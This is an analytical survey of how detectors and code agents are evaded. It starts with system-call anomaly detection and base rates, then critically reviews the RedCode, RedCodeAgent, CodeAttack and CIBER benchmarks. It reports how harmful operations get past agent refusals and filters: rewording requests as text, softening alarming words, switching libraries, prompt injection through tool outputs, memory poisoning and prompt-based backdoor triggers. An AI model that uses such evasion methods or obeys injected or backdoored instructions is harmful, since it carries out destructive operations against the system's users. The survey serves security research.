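Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much checking return addresses helps. They trained detectors on millions of system calls from four file-transfer and web servers, then searched exhaustively for the shortest sequence of calls that would add an account with full privileges undetected. For one version of the Apache web server, the attacker needed at least 28 calls when the detector checked return addresses and stored one previous call. When it stored two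 or more, no undetected sequence existed. Collecting the addresses made a test job take about 6% longer.

However, Gao and colleagues also found a way to forge the return addresses. Their attack wrote a plausible chain of them into the program's memory and still regained control after each system call. It worked on a small program they had written for the demonstration, even against a detector supplied by the inventors of return-address checking. Forgery makes an attack larger, by as much as a few kilobytes for one of the servers, and the flaw being exploited may not leave room for the extra data. The researchers suggested placing the program's functions at random addresses to make forgery harder still, but an attacker whose code can read the program's memory could look the addresses up.

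These replies made mimicry harder, but Inoue and Somayaji argue that this came with more false alarms. A detector that records more about each call has more combinations to learn, and any harmless combination missing from its training data can cause an alarm. The study by Gao and colleagues could not show this increase because it assumed that the training data contained all normal behaviour.

One way to avoid such false alarms is to derive the profile from the program's code instead of from observed runs. The profile then allows every path in the code, including legitimate ones that weren't used during training. But it also allows attacks that use paths in the code, such as a back door hidden in the program. Inoue and Somayaji point out that most of the attacks in the 1996 study exploited errors or dangerous features in existing code. Only the attack that overflowed sendmail's memory could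 reasonably have used mimicry.

Inoue and Somayaji conclude that mimicry was not the main reason few organisations adopted anomaly detection, since attackers can also evade virus scanners and firewalls, which are widely used. They instead blame the need for training and the expectation of frequent false alarms. Somayaji helped create both the 1996 detector and pH, and so had an interest in defending the approach, but a simple calculation supports the concern about false alarms.

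### When attacks are rare

The base rate is the share of monitored events that are attacks. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that if the base rate is low, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Let $I$ mean that an event is part of an intrusion, and let $F$ mean that the detector flags it. The detection rate $P(F \mid I)$ is the share of intrusions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate $P(F \mid \neg I)$ is the share of harmless events that it flags. An operator who has just received an alarm needs to know something else: how likely it is that the alarm is real. Bayes' formula gives the answer:

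$$P(I \mid F) = \frac{P(I)\,P(F \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(F \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(F \mid \neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and experiences two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions, so $P(I) = 0.00002$. With a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives

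$$P(I \mid F) = \frac{0.00002 \times 1}{0.00002 \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 0.001} \approx 0.02$$

Suppose a system records about 100,000 harmless events and two attacks a day. A detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 would still produce about 98% false alarms. The operator would have to look through about 100 of them a day to find the two real ones.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
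|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 100 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 | 58% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Missing nearly a third of the attacks lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%, whereas a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate lowers it to 2%. The site and its two daily intrusions are assumptions, but the conclusion holds for other figures as long as attacks are rare.

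It is less certain how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson compared published test results with a target of one false positive in 100,000 events and a detection rate of 70%. The only study of anomaly detectors he considered suitable reported false positive rates at least ten times the target. Some signature-based detectors came close to the target, as did some methods trained on the system calls of nine privileged programs. The system-call results suggest that a learned profile can be precise when it covers a single program with fixed code, but Axelsson warned against generalising from them because they depended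 on one way of selecting the data.

Axelsson's calculation also limits how much stricter a profile can usefully be made to counter mimicry. A stricter profile may catch a few more attacks, but if it wrongly flags even a few more harmless events in every 100,000, most of its alarms may be false.

### Outside the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but few organisations relied on them to protect their networks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation and spam filtering but not in network intrusion detection. They wrote about network traffic, though much of their argument applies to other kinds of monitoring.

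Part of their answer is that anomaly detection uses machine learning for a task to which it is less suited. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and classifies a new message by which it resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to recognise attacks unlike anything in its training data. This works only if the training data covers nearly all normal activity.

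Normal network traffic is hard to characterize because its volume, connection lengths and mix of applications can vary enormously within hours or even seconds without any attack. Averaging over longer periods makes the traffic look steadier but can hide a brief attack. A detector that performs well on traffic recorded in one laboratory may therefore raise constant alarms on a busy network elsewhere.

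Mistakes are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A false alarm about an intrusion may take an analyst hours to investigate, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Designers of spam filters can accept some missed spam to avoid losing legitimate mail, but an intrusion detector has much less room to trade one kind of error for the other.

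Even when a detector correctly reports unusual activity, the operator still has to work out whether anything is wrong, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. A sudden large transfer may be a theft or a new backup system, and file sharing may be acceptable at a university but forbidden at a company. A detector can identify new activity, but whether that activity is allowed depends on the organisation's rules, which are often vague and may not appear in the training data. Sommer and Paxson therefore advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and explain why the chosen features should distinguish it from legitimate activity, instead of training a general detector and hoping that the anomalies it finds are malicious.

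## RedCode: the same risky operation as code and as words

Attackers evade a classic detector by keeping the harmful effect and changing what the detector examines. RedCode (Guo et al., 2024) tested code agents in a similar way. It kept the operation the same, changed the form of the request and counted how often the agent refused. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used a language model to judge records of agents' behaviour, which was often simulated, so RedCode was the first systematic test of whether code agents would carry out risky operations on a real system. It covered 19 combinations of agent program and model, using models that are now old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

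### One operation in three forms

RedCode-Exec, the larger part of the benchmark, has 25 scenarios. Twelve, such as deleting a system file, come from earlier work on agent safety. The other 13, such as generating a secret key from a predictable number, come from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers wrote a Python program for each scenario, used language models to produce variants, and kept 30 per scenario after checking that each one ran and had the intended effect. They also translated the programs for 20 scenarios into Bash, a command language common on Linux. This produced 750 Python programs and 600 Bash programs. Each appears in three forms, which makes 4,050 test cases.

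A harmless program that fetches a web page shows how the forms differ. As a code snippet, it might look like this, with `ADDRESS` standing for the page's address:

```python
import requests

def fetch_url_content(url):
    print(requests.get(url).text)

fetch_url_content(ADDRESS)
```

The text summary is a request for the agent to create and run a Python script that fetches the content at that address. The code description gives the same request as numbered steps, such as importing the `requests` module and defining a function called `fetch_url_content`.

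GPT-4 wrote the summaries and descriptions, with instructions to include every starting value in the program. A request to delete the file that lists user accounts therefore names that file in all three forms, so an agent that refuses because of the file's name should refuse all three. Summaries mainly leave out the program's syntax and function names, while descriptions often keep the names of modules and functions.

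RedCode tells the agent to execute a code snippet, but asks it to write a program first when given a summary or description. Because the task also changes with the wording, RedCode can't fully separate their effects.

Each case ran in a container, a type of sandbox, with the files, processes and servers the program needed. A script then checked the result. For a deletion, it listed the directory to see whether the file was gone. For a request to read a file, it looked for the file's contents in the output.

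The scripts checked for refusals less rigorously. They searched the agent's response and the program's output for phrases such as "I am sorry", so they could miss a refusal worded differently. They ran this search before checking for the harmful effect, so an agent that apologised and deleted the file anyway would count as having refused. They also counted a command blocked by OpenCodeInterpreter's built-in filter as a refusal.

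### What the agents refused

Guo and colleagues give exact figures for all three forms for one agent. That agent is GPT-3.5 running in ReAct, a framework in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. The table covers the 750 Python programs.

| Form of request | Refused | Harmful effect occurred | Execution failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code snippet | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.6% |
| Text summary | 10.0% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
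| Code description | 5.3% | 88.4% | 6.3% |

The agent refused summaries about half as often as code, and descriptions about half as often as summaries. But summaries led to the harmful effect less often than code did, because many of the programs the agent wrote did not work. Only descriptions made the attack more effective against this agent. With GPT-4 in the same framework, Guo and colleagues found that text generally led to fewer refusals and more successful attacks.

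These results don't fit a simple keyword explanation well. Descriptions keep more of the program's vocabulary than summaries do, so if function and module names triggered refusals, the agent should have refused descriptions more often.

One of the researchers' examples raises the same problem. They gave GPT-3.5 a Bash command that downloads a script from a suspicious address, and it refused, reasoning that scripts from unknown sources call for caution. They then asked for the same download in a sentence that named the same program and address, and the agent wrote the command itself and ran it. A lack of suspicious names therefore can't explain why it accepted the second request. This is only one case, but it suggests that the agent was more wary of a finished command than of a request to write one.

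Agents also usually refused Python more often than Bash in the same scenario, and with GPT-4 this gap appeared in almost every form of request. Guo and colleagues suggest that models may treat Python tasks as riskier, or may be more cautious with Python because they are better at it. In one example, GPT-3.5 refused a Python program that used `eval`, a function that runs text as code, to list the files in a directory. It accepted a Bash version that listed the same directory with Bash's own `eval` command, so the word `eval` alone did not trigger the refusal.

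Agents were most likely to refuse to add a harmful alias to a user's settings. Such an alias is a shortcut that makes an ordinary command do something destructive. They also often refused to delete system files. They rarely refused to run buggy code, such as a program that encrypts passwords weakly or has no rule for unexpected input. Guo and colleagues think the danger is less obvious in these cases. But running a faulty program is usually less harmful than deleting a system file, and a developer may have a good reason to do it. The difference could therefore come as easily from a model that weighs consequences as from one that matches names. Nine of the 25 scenarios involve buggy code, so RedCode's overall attack success rate looks more alarming than it should.

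Two scenarios that read the same sensitive files are better evidence that agents react to the form of an operation. In one, the program opens a file by its usual path. In the other, it reaches the file by going up and across from a different directory, a known attack technique called path traversal. Although the effect was the same, agents refused the second more often, a pattern that resembles misuse detection.

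The researchers also put a persuasive introduction before the code, urging the agent to run it as a learning exercise. GPT-3.5's refusal rate rose from 19.1% to 33.6%, even though the program was unchanged. This suggests that an obvious attempt at persuasion can make an agent more likely to refuse.

### Alarming words in web addresses

The most direct evidence of keyword matching comes from a scenario in which the agent fetches a harmful web page. The original addresses contained words such as "abusive" and "dangerous". When Guo and colleagues replaced these words with random characters and left the content of the pages unchanged, the rejection rate of OpenCodeInterpreter with a 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 0.8%. The agent's built-in filter targets commands, so the model itself was probably responding to the words in the addresses.

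The attack success rate rose much less, from 52.5% to 59.2%. The agent accepted many more requests but failed to complete most of the additional ones. Hiding the words would therefore help an attacker less than the fall in refusals suggests.

The test also does not establish that the model ignored what the request meant. Before opening the page, the agent could judge its content only from the address, so a word like "dangerous" was a reasonable ground for suspicion. Replacing that word removed both the keyword and the evidence of danger. Deleting the list of user accounts is different, because the harm is clear from the request itself. A stricter test would use plainly harmless operations with alarming names, such as deleting an empty scratch file called "malware", but RedCode has no harmless cases. The address test also covered only one agent and one scenario.

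### Why words might get through

One of the two explanations Guo and colleagues offer for their results is that text seems less risky because it is still a step away from execution. This fits the download example.

Detailed instructions also help an agent succeed. When GPT-3.5 received a summary asking it to send a system file to a server, the server returned an error, and the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished the task. With a step-by-step description, the agent sent the file. This can explain why descriptions had a higher attack success rate than summaries, but not why the agent also refused them less often. A list of ordinary programming steps may make the task look routine, though RedCode did not test this.

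The researchers also tried adding safety guidance to GPT-3.5's standing instructions. In the most effective version, they told the model to assess the risks before running any code and to avoid harmful actions.

| Form of request | Refused without safety instructions | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Code snippet | 19.1% | 35.9% |
| Text summary | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Code description | 5.3% | 10.9% |

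Safety instructions roughly doubled refusals for every form of request. Guo and colleagues conclude that the instructions are less effective for text because refusals rose by fewer percentage points there. The instructions made the agent more cautious in general but did not close the gap between code and words, and risky operations described in words still succeeded 83.2% of the time.

### When code hides a harmful request

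The other part of the benchmark, RedCode-Gen, seems to have produced the opposite result. It contains 160 requests for malware, such as ransomware and spyware. Each request gives the name and inputs of a Python function, followed by a docstring that explains in English what the function should do. The model has to write the rest.

Guo and colleagues found that even models that normally reject plain-language requests for malware rarely refused requests in this format. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them, and DeepSeekCoder, a model specialised in programming, refused 11.3%. When the models could test and revise their code as agents, the refusal rate fell to 11.3% for GPT-4 and 1.3% for DeepSeekCoder.

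Keywords do not easily explain this result, because the requests did not hide their purpose. The researchers' adware example has "adware" in the function's name and describes the program's behaviour as an attack. However, it asks for a function that "simulates" the attack, which may have made the request seem like an exercise.

There were also large exceptions. Claude Opus refused 98.9% of the requests, and GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% when it was not working as an agent. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study involving five of the RedCode researchers, used the same requests and found that OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of them, while a ReAct agent refused 34%.

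RedCode-Gen also has no plain-language version of its 160 requests, so the researchers had to compare their results with results from other benchmarks. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious coding requests and warned against such comparisons because the sets differ in content and scoring.

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison, disguising harmful requests in English as programming tasks. They used a collection of 520 requests, only 129 of which, by Young and Moody's count, asked for a program. They put each request inside an unfinished program and asked the model to complete it, so that the harmful answer became part of the code. On a sample of 50 requests in plain text, Claude-2 and a version of GPT-4 gave no harmful answers.

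Ren and colleagues tried three ways of storing the request in the program and measured the average attack success rate across eight models:

| How the program stored the request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As a complete sentence | 51% |
| As separate words in order | 68% |
| As separate words in reverse order | 78% |

The first version left the sentence intact, so its success can't be due to a missing keyword. The other two broke the sentence up, much as packet fragmentation breaks up a telltale string, and generally worked better. But for the smallest Llama-2 model, reversing the words reduced the success rate from 88% to 54% because the model often misunderstood the task.

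The attack also succeeded more often after changes that did nothing to hide the request. Putting a harmless sorting program before the request raised the success rate on Claude-2 from 36% to 54%, and switching from Python to Go raised it from 24% to 74%. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on code taught the models to prioritize completing a program over avoiding harm.

Keywords may still affect whether a model refuses. *RMCBench* (2024) tested 11 models and found that they were less likely to refuse when malicious keywords were replaced with descriptions of what the program should do. But the same models refused 40.4% of malicious requests in text and only 11.5% of requests to complete or translate malicious code.

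### Is code what gets caught?

CodeAttack did not make refusals more likely, which suggests that agents don't simply catch harmful code and miss harmful words. The results may differ because the code serves different purposes. A RedCode-Exec snippet is the harmful operation itself, written out in full. In CodeAttack, the code wraps a request in English, and in RedCode-Gen it frames an English comment.

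Perhaps models have learned to recognise both dangerous commands in code and harmful requests in plain English, but recognise each less reliably when it appears in another form. The comparison with signatures would still hold, since a detector can have signatures for both. But the explanation would be much less informative, because predicting which disguises will work would require knowing in advance which forms the model recognises.

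A later test casts doubt even on the original result. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports RedCode-Exec tests on a range of agents, including commercial ones with newer models. The main experiment disguised the operations as routine engineering work, but the researchers first made the requests directly. With these direct requests, agents refused text more often than code in 11 of 14 combinations of agent and model. The table gives some of these results.

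| Agent | Model | Code refused | Text refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 38.3% | 56.0% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.1 | 12.0% | 85.9% |
| CodeAct | GPT-5.1 | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.1 | 17.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 33.7% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | CodeLlama 13B | 35.6% | 21.5% |

Newer models can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4o in ReAct was also in the original study. Differences in the agents' instructions, the choice of cases or the scoring may have contributed. The agent program also affects refusal rates, since GPT-5.1 refused 86% of text requests in ReAct but only 14% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

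Ge and colleagues report average refusal rates of 44% for code and 28% for text, which would agree with RedCode, but the 14 individual results average about 32% for code and 48% for text. If the individual results are right, whether agents refuse text less often than code depends on the agent and the test, and a general theory of how agents detect harm should not assume that they do.

### What automated search found

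RedCode used fixed requests, but a real attacker can revise a request after a refusal. RedCodeAgent, a language-model agent from the 2025 follow-up study, automates this revision. It sends a request to the target, checks in a sandbox whether the harmful effect occurred, and if not, chooses a tool to help rewrite the request. It also stores what worked and uses it in similar cases.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 810 requests in words from an expanded version of RedCode-Exec.

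| Target | Attack success rate, original requests | With RedCodeAgent | Rejection rate, original requests | With RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 72.5% | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 75.9% | 11.4% | 3.0% |

In 82 cases against OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 against ReAct, RedCodeAgent succeeded where every other method failed. But much of its advantage came from having several attempts. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, the original request and four standard jailbreak methods, which rewrite a request to avoid refusal, were tried in turn. At least one succeeded in 68.6% of cases, only about four percentage points below RedCodeAgent's result.

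When used alone, none of the four jailbreak methods had a higher attack success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter than the original requests, and one reduced the rate to 29.3%. These methods were designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, whereas a code agent also has to produce a program that works. One method turned a coding request into a story about a fictional character, and OpenCodeInterpreter replied that it could help only with computer science.

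Two of RedCodeAgent's successful techniques resemble ways of evading signature matching. One was to suggest different code for the same operation. Agents usually refused to delete a protected file with the common Python functions, but sometimes deleted it when the request suggested a less common library. Using an equivalent command can also get past OpenCodeInterpreter's filter if that command is not on its list, just as an altered virus can get past a scanner.

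The other technique was to soften the wording, for example by changing "dangerous alias" to "customized alias". This leaves the resulting command unchanged, so it can't help evade a filter that examines only the code. It can work only by changing how the model responds to the request.

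## CIBER: testing the disguise effect across agents and models

When a harmful request to a code agent succeeds because it is written in natural language rather than code, it may have got past the agent's filter, its model or both. CIBER, which Ba and colleagues published in February 2026, seems well suited to showing which defence failed, because it ran the same requests on an agent program that reportedly has a syntax filter and on one without a filter. Ba and colleagues conclude that natural language gets past both the filter and the model, but their detailed results suggest that the filter had little to do with the natural-language requests' success.

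### Four ways to deliver a request

The researchers took RedCode's 25 scenarios, with 30 cases each, and delivered every request by four routes:

1. In direct prompt injection, the request is in the user's message. The researchers added a demand for strict obedience to requests in words, and a friendly invitation to fix the code together to requests in code.
2. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls what a tool returns. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's own code with harmful code just before execution. In OpenInterpreter, they put the harmful request into the output of the previous step, so that the model would write the harmful code next.
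3. In memory poisoning, a fake conversation comes before the request. In it, the user asks for something harmful, the assistant does it and the user praises the result.
4. In a prompt-based backdoor, an extra rule in the agent's standing instructions tells it to carry out the operation whenever a certain trigger appears.

The attacker in these tests knows how the agent program works and can watch its replies, but cannot see inside the model.

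OpenCodeInterpreter ran with three specialised models: two versions of CodeLlama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion. They belong to a family that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, in *OpenCodeInterpreter*, describe as built for generating, executing and refining code. OpenInterpreter ran with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

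Four routes, 25 scenarios, 30 cases, three forms of request and six models make 54,000 tests. The researchers ran another 3,000 with GPT-3.5-Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter to compare the two agent programs while running the same model, but they used only text summaries for these.

CIBER counts an attack as successful only if a script finds a harmful change to the system. Taken literally, this rule excludes reading a secret file, which changes nothing. Ba and colleagues nevertheless report high success rates for such attacks, so their scripts must have handled them some other way.

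### Results by route and form

In each cell, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the rejection rate.

| Route | Text summary | Code description | Code snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 59.0% / 13.8% | 75.5% / 10.7% | 54.1% / 21.9% |
| Indirect injection | 71.7% / 12.0% | 75.9% / 9.3% | 64.2% / 9.8% |
| Memory poisoning | 74.4% / 12.1% | 75.4% / 9.2% | 61.0% / 21.7% |
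| Backdoor | 17.4% / 6.4% | 23.3% / 4.4% | 14.4% / 2.6% |
| Average | 55.6% / 11.1% | 62.5% / 8.4% | 48.4% / 14.0% |

Descriptions had the highest success rate on every route. They beat snippets by 14 points and summaries by about half that, although summaries are also in words. Detail must therefore matter as well as wording, as RedCode already suggested.

Rejection rates were less regular. Under direct injection and memory poisoning, agents rejected snippets much more often than descriptions. Under indirect injection, the two rates were almost equal, and with the backdoor, agents rejected snippets less often than descriptions.

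Ba and colleagues emphasise that fake histories and manipulated tool outputs worked better than direct requests, and attribute this to agents trusting their own records. They did work better with summaries, but with descriptions the three routes had almost identical success rates, so an attacker who could spell out the steps gained nothing on average from using a trusted channel.

The backdoor's low average comes mainly from the specialised models, which almost never acted on the trigger. OpenCodeInterpreter's design did not protect them, since GPT-3.5-Turbo acted on the trigger in 65.9% of cases when it ran in the same program.

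### The explanation from pattern matching

Ba and colleagues argue that descriptions get past two layers of defence. At the syntax layer, the request contains no code for a structural check to examine. At the intent layer, a list of programming steps looks like an ordinary coding task, so it does not trigger the model's safety training.

A syntax filter examines the program the model writes, not the request, so the argument about the syntax layer does not work as stated. Ba and colleagues also offer a better version. They suggest that a model given a snippet tends to reproduce it exactly, so the filter finds the syntax on its list. A model given a description in words can write a different program with the same effect, which may contain nothing on the list. This would be classic signature evasion, with the model doing the rewriting that virus writers once had to do.

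They find further support in a ranking of the 25 scenarios by what they call a security score:

$$\text{security score} = \text{rejection rate} - \text{attack success rate}$$

The scenarios fall into three layers, divided at scores of 0 and −50:

- The top layer contains explicit threats, such as deleting system files.
- The middle layer contains technical flaws that take expertise to recognise, such as weak encryption.
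- The bottom layer contains operations that look ordinary but are harmful in context, such as reading sensitive files, along with some that call for a value judgement.

Ba and colleagues attribute the agents' success in the top layer to keyword blacklists and to pattern-matching rules in the safety training data. They say that agents defend "robustly" against explicit threats, but a positive score means only that rejections outnumber successful attacks. A scenario in which agents rejected 45% of the requests and carried out 40% would score +5 and belong to the top layer. The scores show only that agents resist explicit threats better than the others.

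The ranking also does not show that keywords are responsible. Deleting a sensitive file and reading it both involve naming the file, so a defence that reacted to file names should have caught both. Agents may have reacted to the names of deletion functions, which would still be pattern matching. But they may have treated deletion as more serious because it destroys something.

### How much of the gap is refusal?

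If refusals caused the whole difference between snippets and descriptions, the success rate would rise by as much as the rejection rate fell. The averages show otherwise:

$$\text{success: } 62.5 - 48.4 = 14.1 \qquad \text{rejection: } 14.0 - 8.4 = 5.6$$

Fewer rejections can therefore account for at most 40% of the gap. The other 8.5 points come from cases in which the agent went along with the request but did not cause the harmful effect, which happened with 37.6% of snippets and 29.1% of descriptions.

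The division is clearer when the two agent programs are considered separately. The averages below are simple means of the results for each model and route. Ba and colleagues report those results but not the averages.

| Agent program | Form of request | Harmful effect | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Description | 56.9% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Snippet | 42.0% | 23.7% | 34.4% |
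| OpenInterpreter | Description | 68.2% | 5.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenInterpreter | Snippet | 55.0% | 4.3% | 40.7% |

Descriptions succeeded more often than snippets, by 14.9 points in OpenCodeInterpreter and 13.2 points in OpenInterpreter. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the syntax explanation, because OpenInterpreter ran without a filter and its models rejected snippets slightly less often than descriptions. Its entire gap comes from cases where the agent accepted a snippet but did no harm.

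The wording of the tests may be part of the reason. Under direct injection, the agent was told to obey a request written in plain language but was invited to help fix a code snippet. A model that took the invitation literally might explain or correct the code instead of running it. RedCode had a similar weakness, since its task also changed with the form of the request.

This can't be the whole reason. OpenInterpreter's largest gap was under indirect injection, where the harmful text arrived in a tool's output. Descriptions succeeded in 74.1% of those cases and snippets in 51.7%. Perhaps a bare snippet in a tool's output does not look like an instruction, whereas a description opens with an instruction to create and execute a script. The gap almost disappeared (74.4% and 73.7%) under memory poisoning, where a fake history showed the agent what to do.

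### Filter or model?

In OpenCodeInterpreter, rejections could still account for most of the gap. Ba and colleagues compare the two agent programs under direct injection, and the table gives the average rejection rates, again calculated from the results for individual models.

| Agent program | Summaries | Descriptions | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 17.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
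| OpenInterpreter | 9.5% | 6.8% | 6.4% |

Ba and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenCodeInterpreter's syntax filter blocks snippets but not descriptions. That is the natural reading, but the two programs ran different models, which could equally explain the result.

The memory poisoning results suggest that the choice of model also matters. Behind the same filter, the rejection rate for snippets was 17.5% with the smaller CodeLlama model, 50.0% with the larger one and 54.1% with the DeepSeek model. If all three models had copied out the snippets, as hypothesized, the filter would have received nearly the same programs and should have blocked about the same share. With the smaller CodeLlama model, the form of the request made almost no difference to the success rate of memory poisoning, which was between 75% and 76% for all three forms.

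Indirect injection in OpenCodeInterpreter comes close to testing the filter alone, because the harmful code went straight into execution and the model had no chance to refuse. The rejection rate was about 16% for every form of request and differed little between models. For snippets it averaged 16.6%, less than half their rate under direct injection. If the filter were catching the exact syntax of the snippets, it should have caught at least as many here. This remains uncertain because Ba and colleagues do not say whether the substituted code entered before or after the filter.

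The extra tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo help here, since they keep the model fixed and change the agent program.

| Route, text summaries only | Rejected in OpenInterpreter | Rejected in OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Indirect injection | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Memory poisoning | 0.0% | 14.9% |

OpenCodeInterpreter evidently adds some rejections of requests in words. Its specialised models also rejected 13.5% to 16.9% of descriptions on these three routes, so the program seems to produce a baseline rejection rate of about 15% whichever model is running and whether the request is in words or code. Snippets drew a further 23 to 25 points of rejections under direct injection and memory poisoning, and the increase varied with the model. This pattern suggests that the disguise effect in OpenCodeInterpreter's rejections comes from the models.

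It is unclear which cases make up the floor. Each scenario accounts for 4% of the cases, so four scenarios that always ended in a "rejection" would be enough to produce it. The program may have blocked those operations. But CIBER also counts a failure to retrieve the information the attacker wanted as a rejection, so some of the programs may have run and returned nothing useful.

The additional rejections of snippets are similarly ambiguous. A model that responded to the invitation by commenting on the code without running it would have changed nothing on the system and retrieved nothing, so the script could have scored the response as a safe rejection even if the model had no objection to the request.

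A 2026 study by Ge and colleagues, which reused the RedCode requests of Guo and colleagues, provides some outside support for a real difference in this agent. In that study, OpenCodeInterpreter with CodeLlama 13B refused 35.6% of code requests and 21.5% of text requests. CIBER's direct-injection figures for its 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model are 39.6% for snippets and 15.7% for either form in words. Most of the other agent-model combinations in Ge and colleagues' study refused text more often than code, so the effect may be particular to models like these.

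Testing GPT-3.5-Turbo with both snippets and descriptions in each agent program would directly separate the filter's effect from the model's. The model rejected almost none of either in OpenInterpreter, so if OpenCodeInterpreter rejected many more snippets than descriptions, the difference would come from the program. Ba and colleagues had what they needed for this test but compared the programs using only summaries.

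The extra rejections did little to protect the system overall. The average attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 63.2% in OpenInterpreter and 60.0% in OpenCodeInterpreter. Memory poisoning succeeded less often in OpenCodeInterpreter than in OpenInterpreter (66.9% versus 87.1%), but the backdoor succeeded more often (38.0% versus 28.5%).

### What OpenCodeInterpreter checks

According to Ba and colleagues, OpenCodeInterpreter's filter uses static analysis to scan a program's syntax tree, a map of its grammatical structure, for forbidden syntax before the program runs. The code of the project's official demo, which is public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, contains something much more limited.

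The demo parses each program before running it, but the only function it looks for is `input()`, which makes a Python program wait for someone to type. If it finds a call to `input()`, it does not run the program and asks the model to write the values into the code instead. The check is presumably meant to keep programs from hanging, and it would let through a program that deletes files.

The program then goes to a Jupyter kernel, a process that runs Python code and returns the output. A copy of the component that handles this step, also on Hugging Face, sends the code to the kernel without inspecting it and stops waiting after 20 seconds. But the component also runs set-up code when the kernel starts, which could disable dangerous functions before the model's program arrives. Some guard of this kind probably exists, because according to the demo's notice users can't install packages or read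 and write files there, and RedCode's scripts counted commands that a built-in filter had blocked.

Unlike a syntax filter, such a guard would act whenever the program called a disabled function, whatever the code looked like. A model could still evade it by choosing a function that was not disabled, as with any blocklist. But the guard would not react to the form of the user's request, so one would expect it to produce the same minimum rejection rate for requests written in words and in code.

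Ba and colleagues may have used a version with a stricter check than the public demo. If they used the public version, the syntax filter central to their explanation hardly exists. The disclaimer in a copy of the project's documentation, Hugging Face's *OpenCodeInterpreter Demo*, describes it as an academic project that is "not designed to be fully secure against all forms of code attacks".

The description of OpenInterpreter as having no filter also needs a qualification. Open Interpreter's documentation lists the model's own safety training as a primary safeguard, and says GPT-4 refuses to run a command that would erase the machine's files because it understands what the command would do. But the documentation also lists user confirmation before code runs. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* describes an optional, experimental setting that turns off automatic execution and scans the generated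 code for vulnerabilities. An automated benchmark has no user to confirm the code, so CIBER tested the program with little protection beyond the model.

### The models that break the pattern

Under direct injection, none of OpenInterpreter's three models showed the expected pattern of rejecting snippets noticeably more often than descriptions. GPT-4o came closest, rejecting 6.0% of snippets and 5.2% of descriptions.

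| Model, direct injection | Form of request | Harmful effect | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Summary | 67.5% | 4.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Description | 82.3% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Snippet | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summary | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Description | 70.4% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Snippet | 42.4% | 13.1% | 44.5% |

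GPT-3.5-Turbo was most vulnerable to plain code, a weakness Ba and colleagues call "blind execution". It rejected nothing in that form, so describing the task in words could not reduce refusals, and the model did not have to write the program itself. A model's response to code can vary, though. When snippets reached GPT-3.5-Turbo through a tool's output, they succeeded in only 50.5% of cases, well below the 75.7% for descriptions. In RedCode, GPT-3.5 running in ReAct had refused 19.1% of snippets. The agent program, its instructions and the way each benchmark presents the code evidently all matter.

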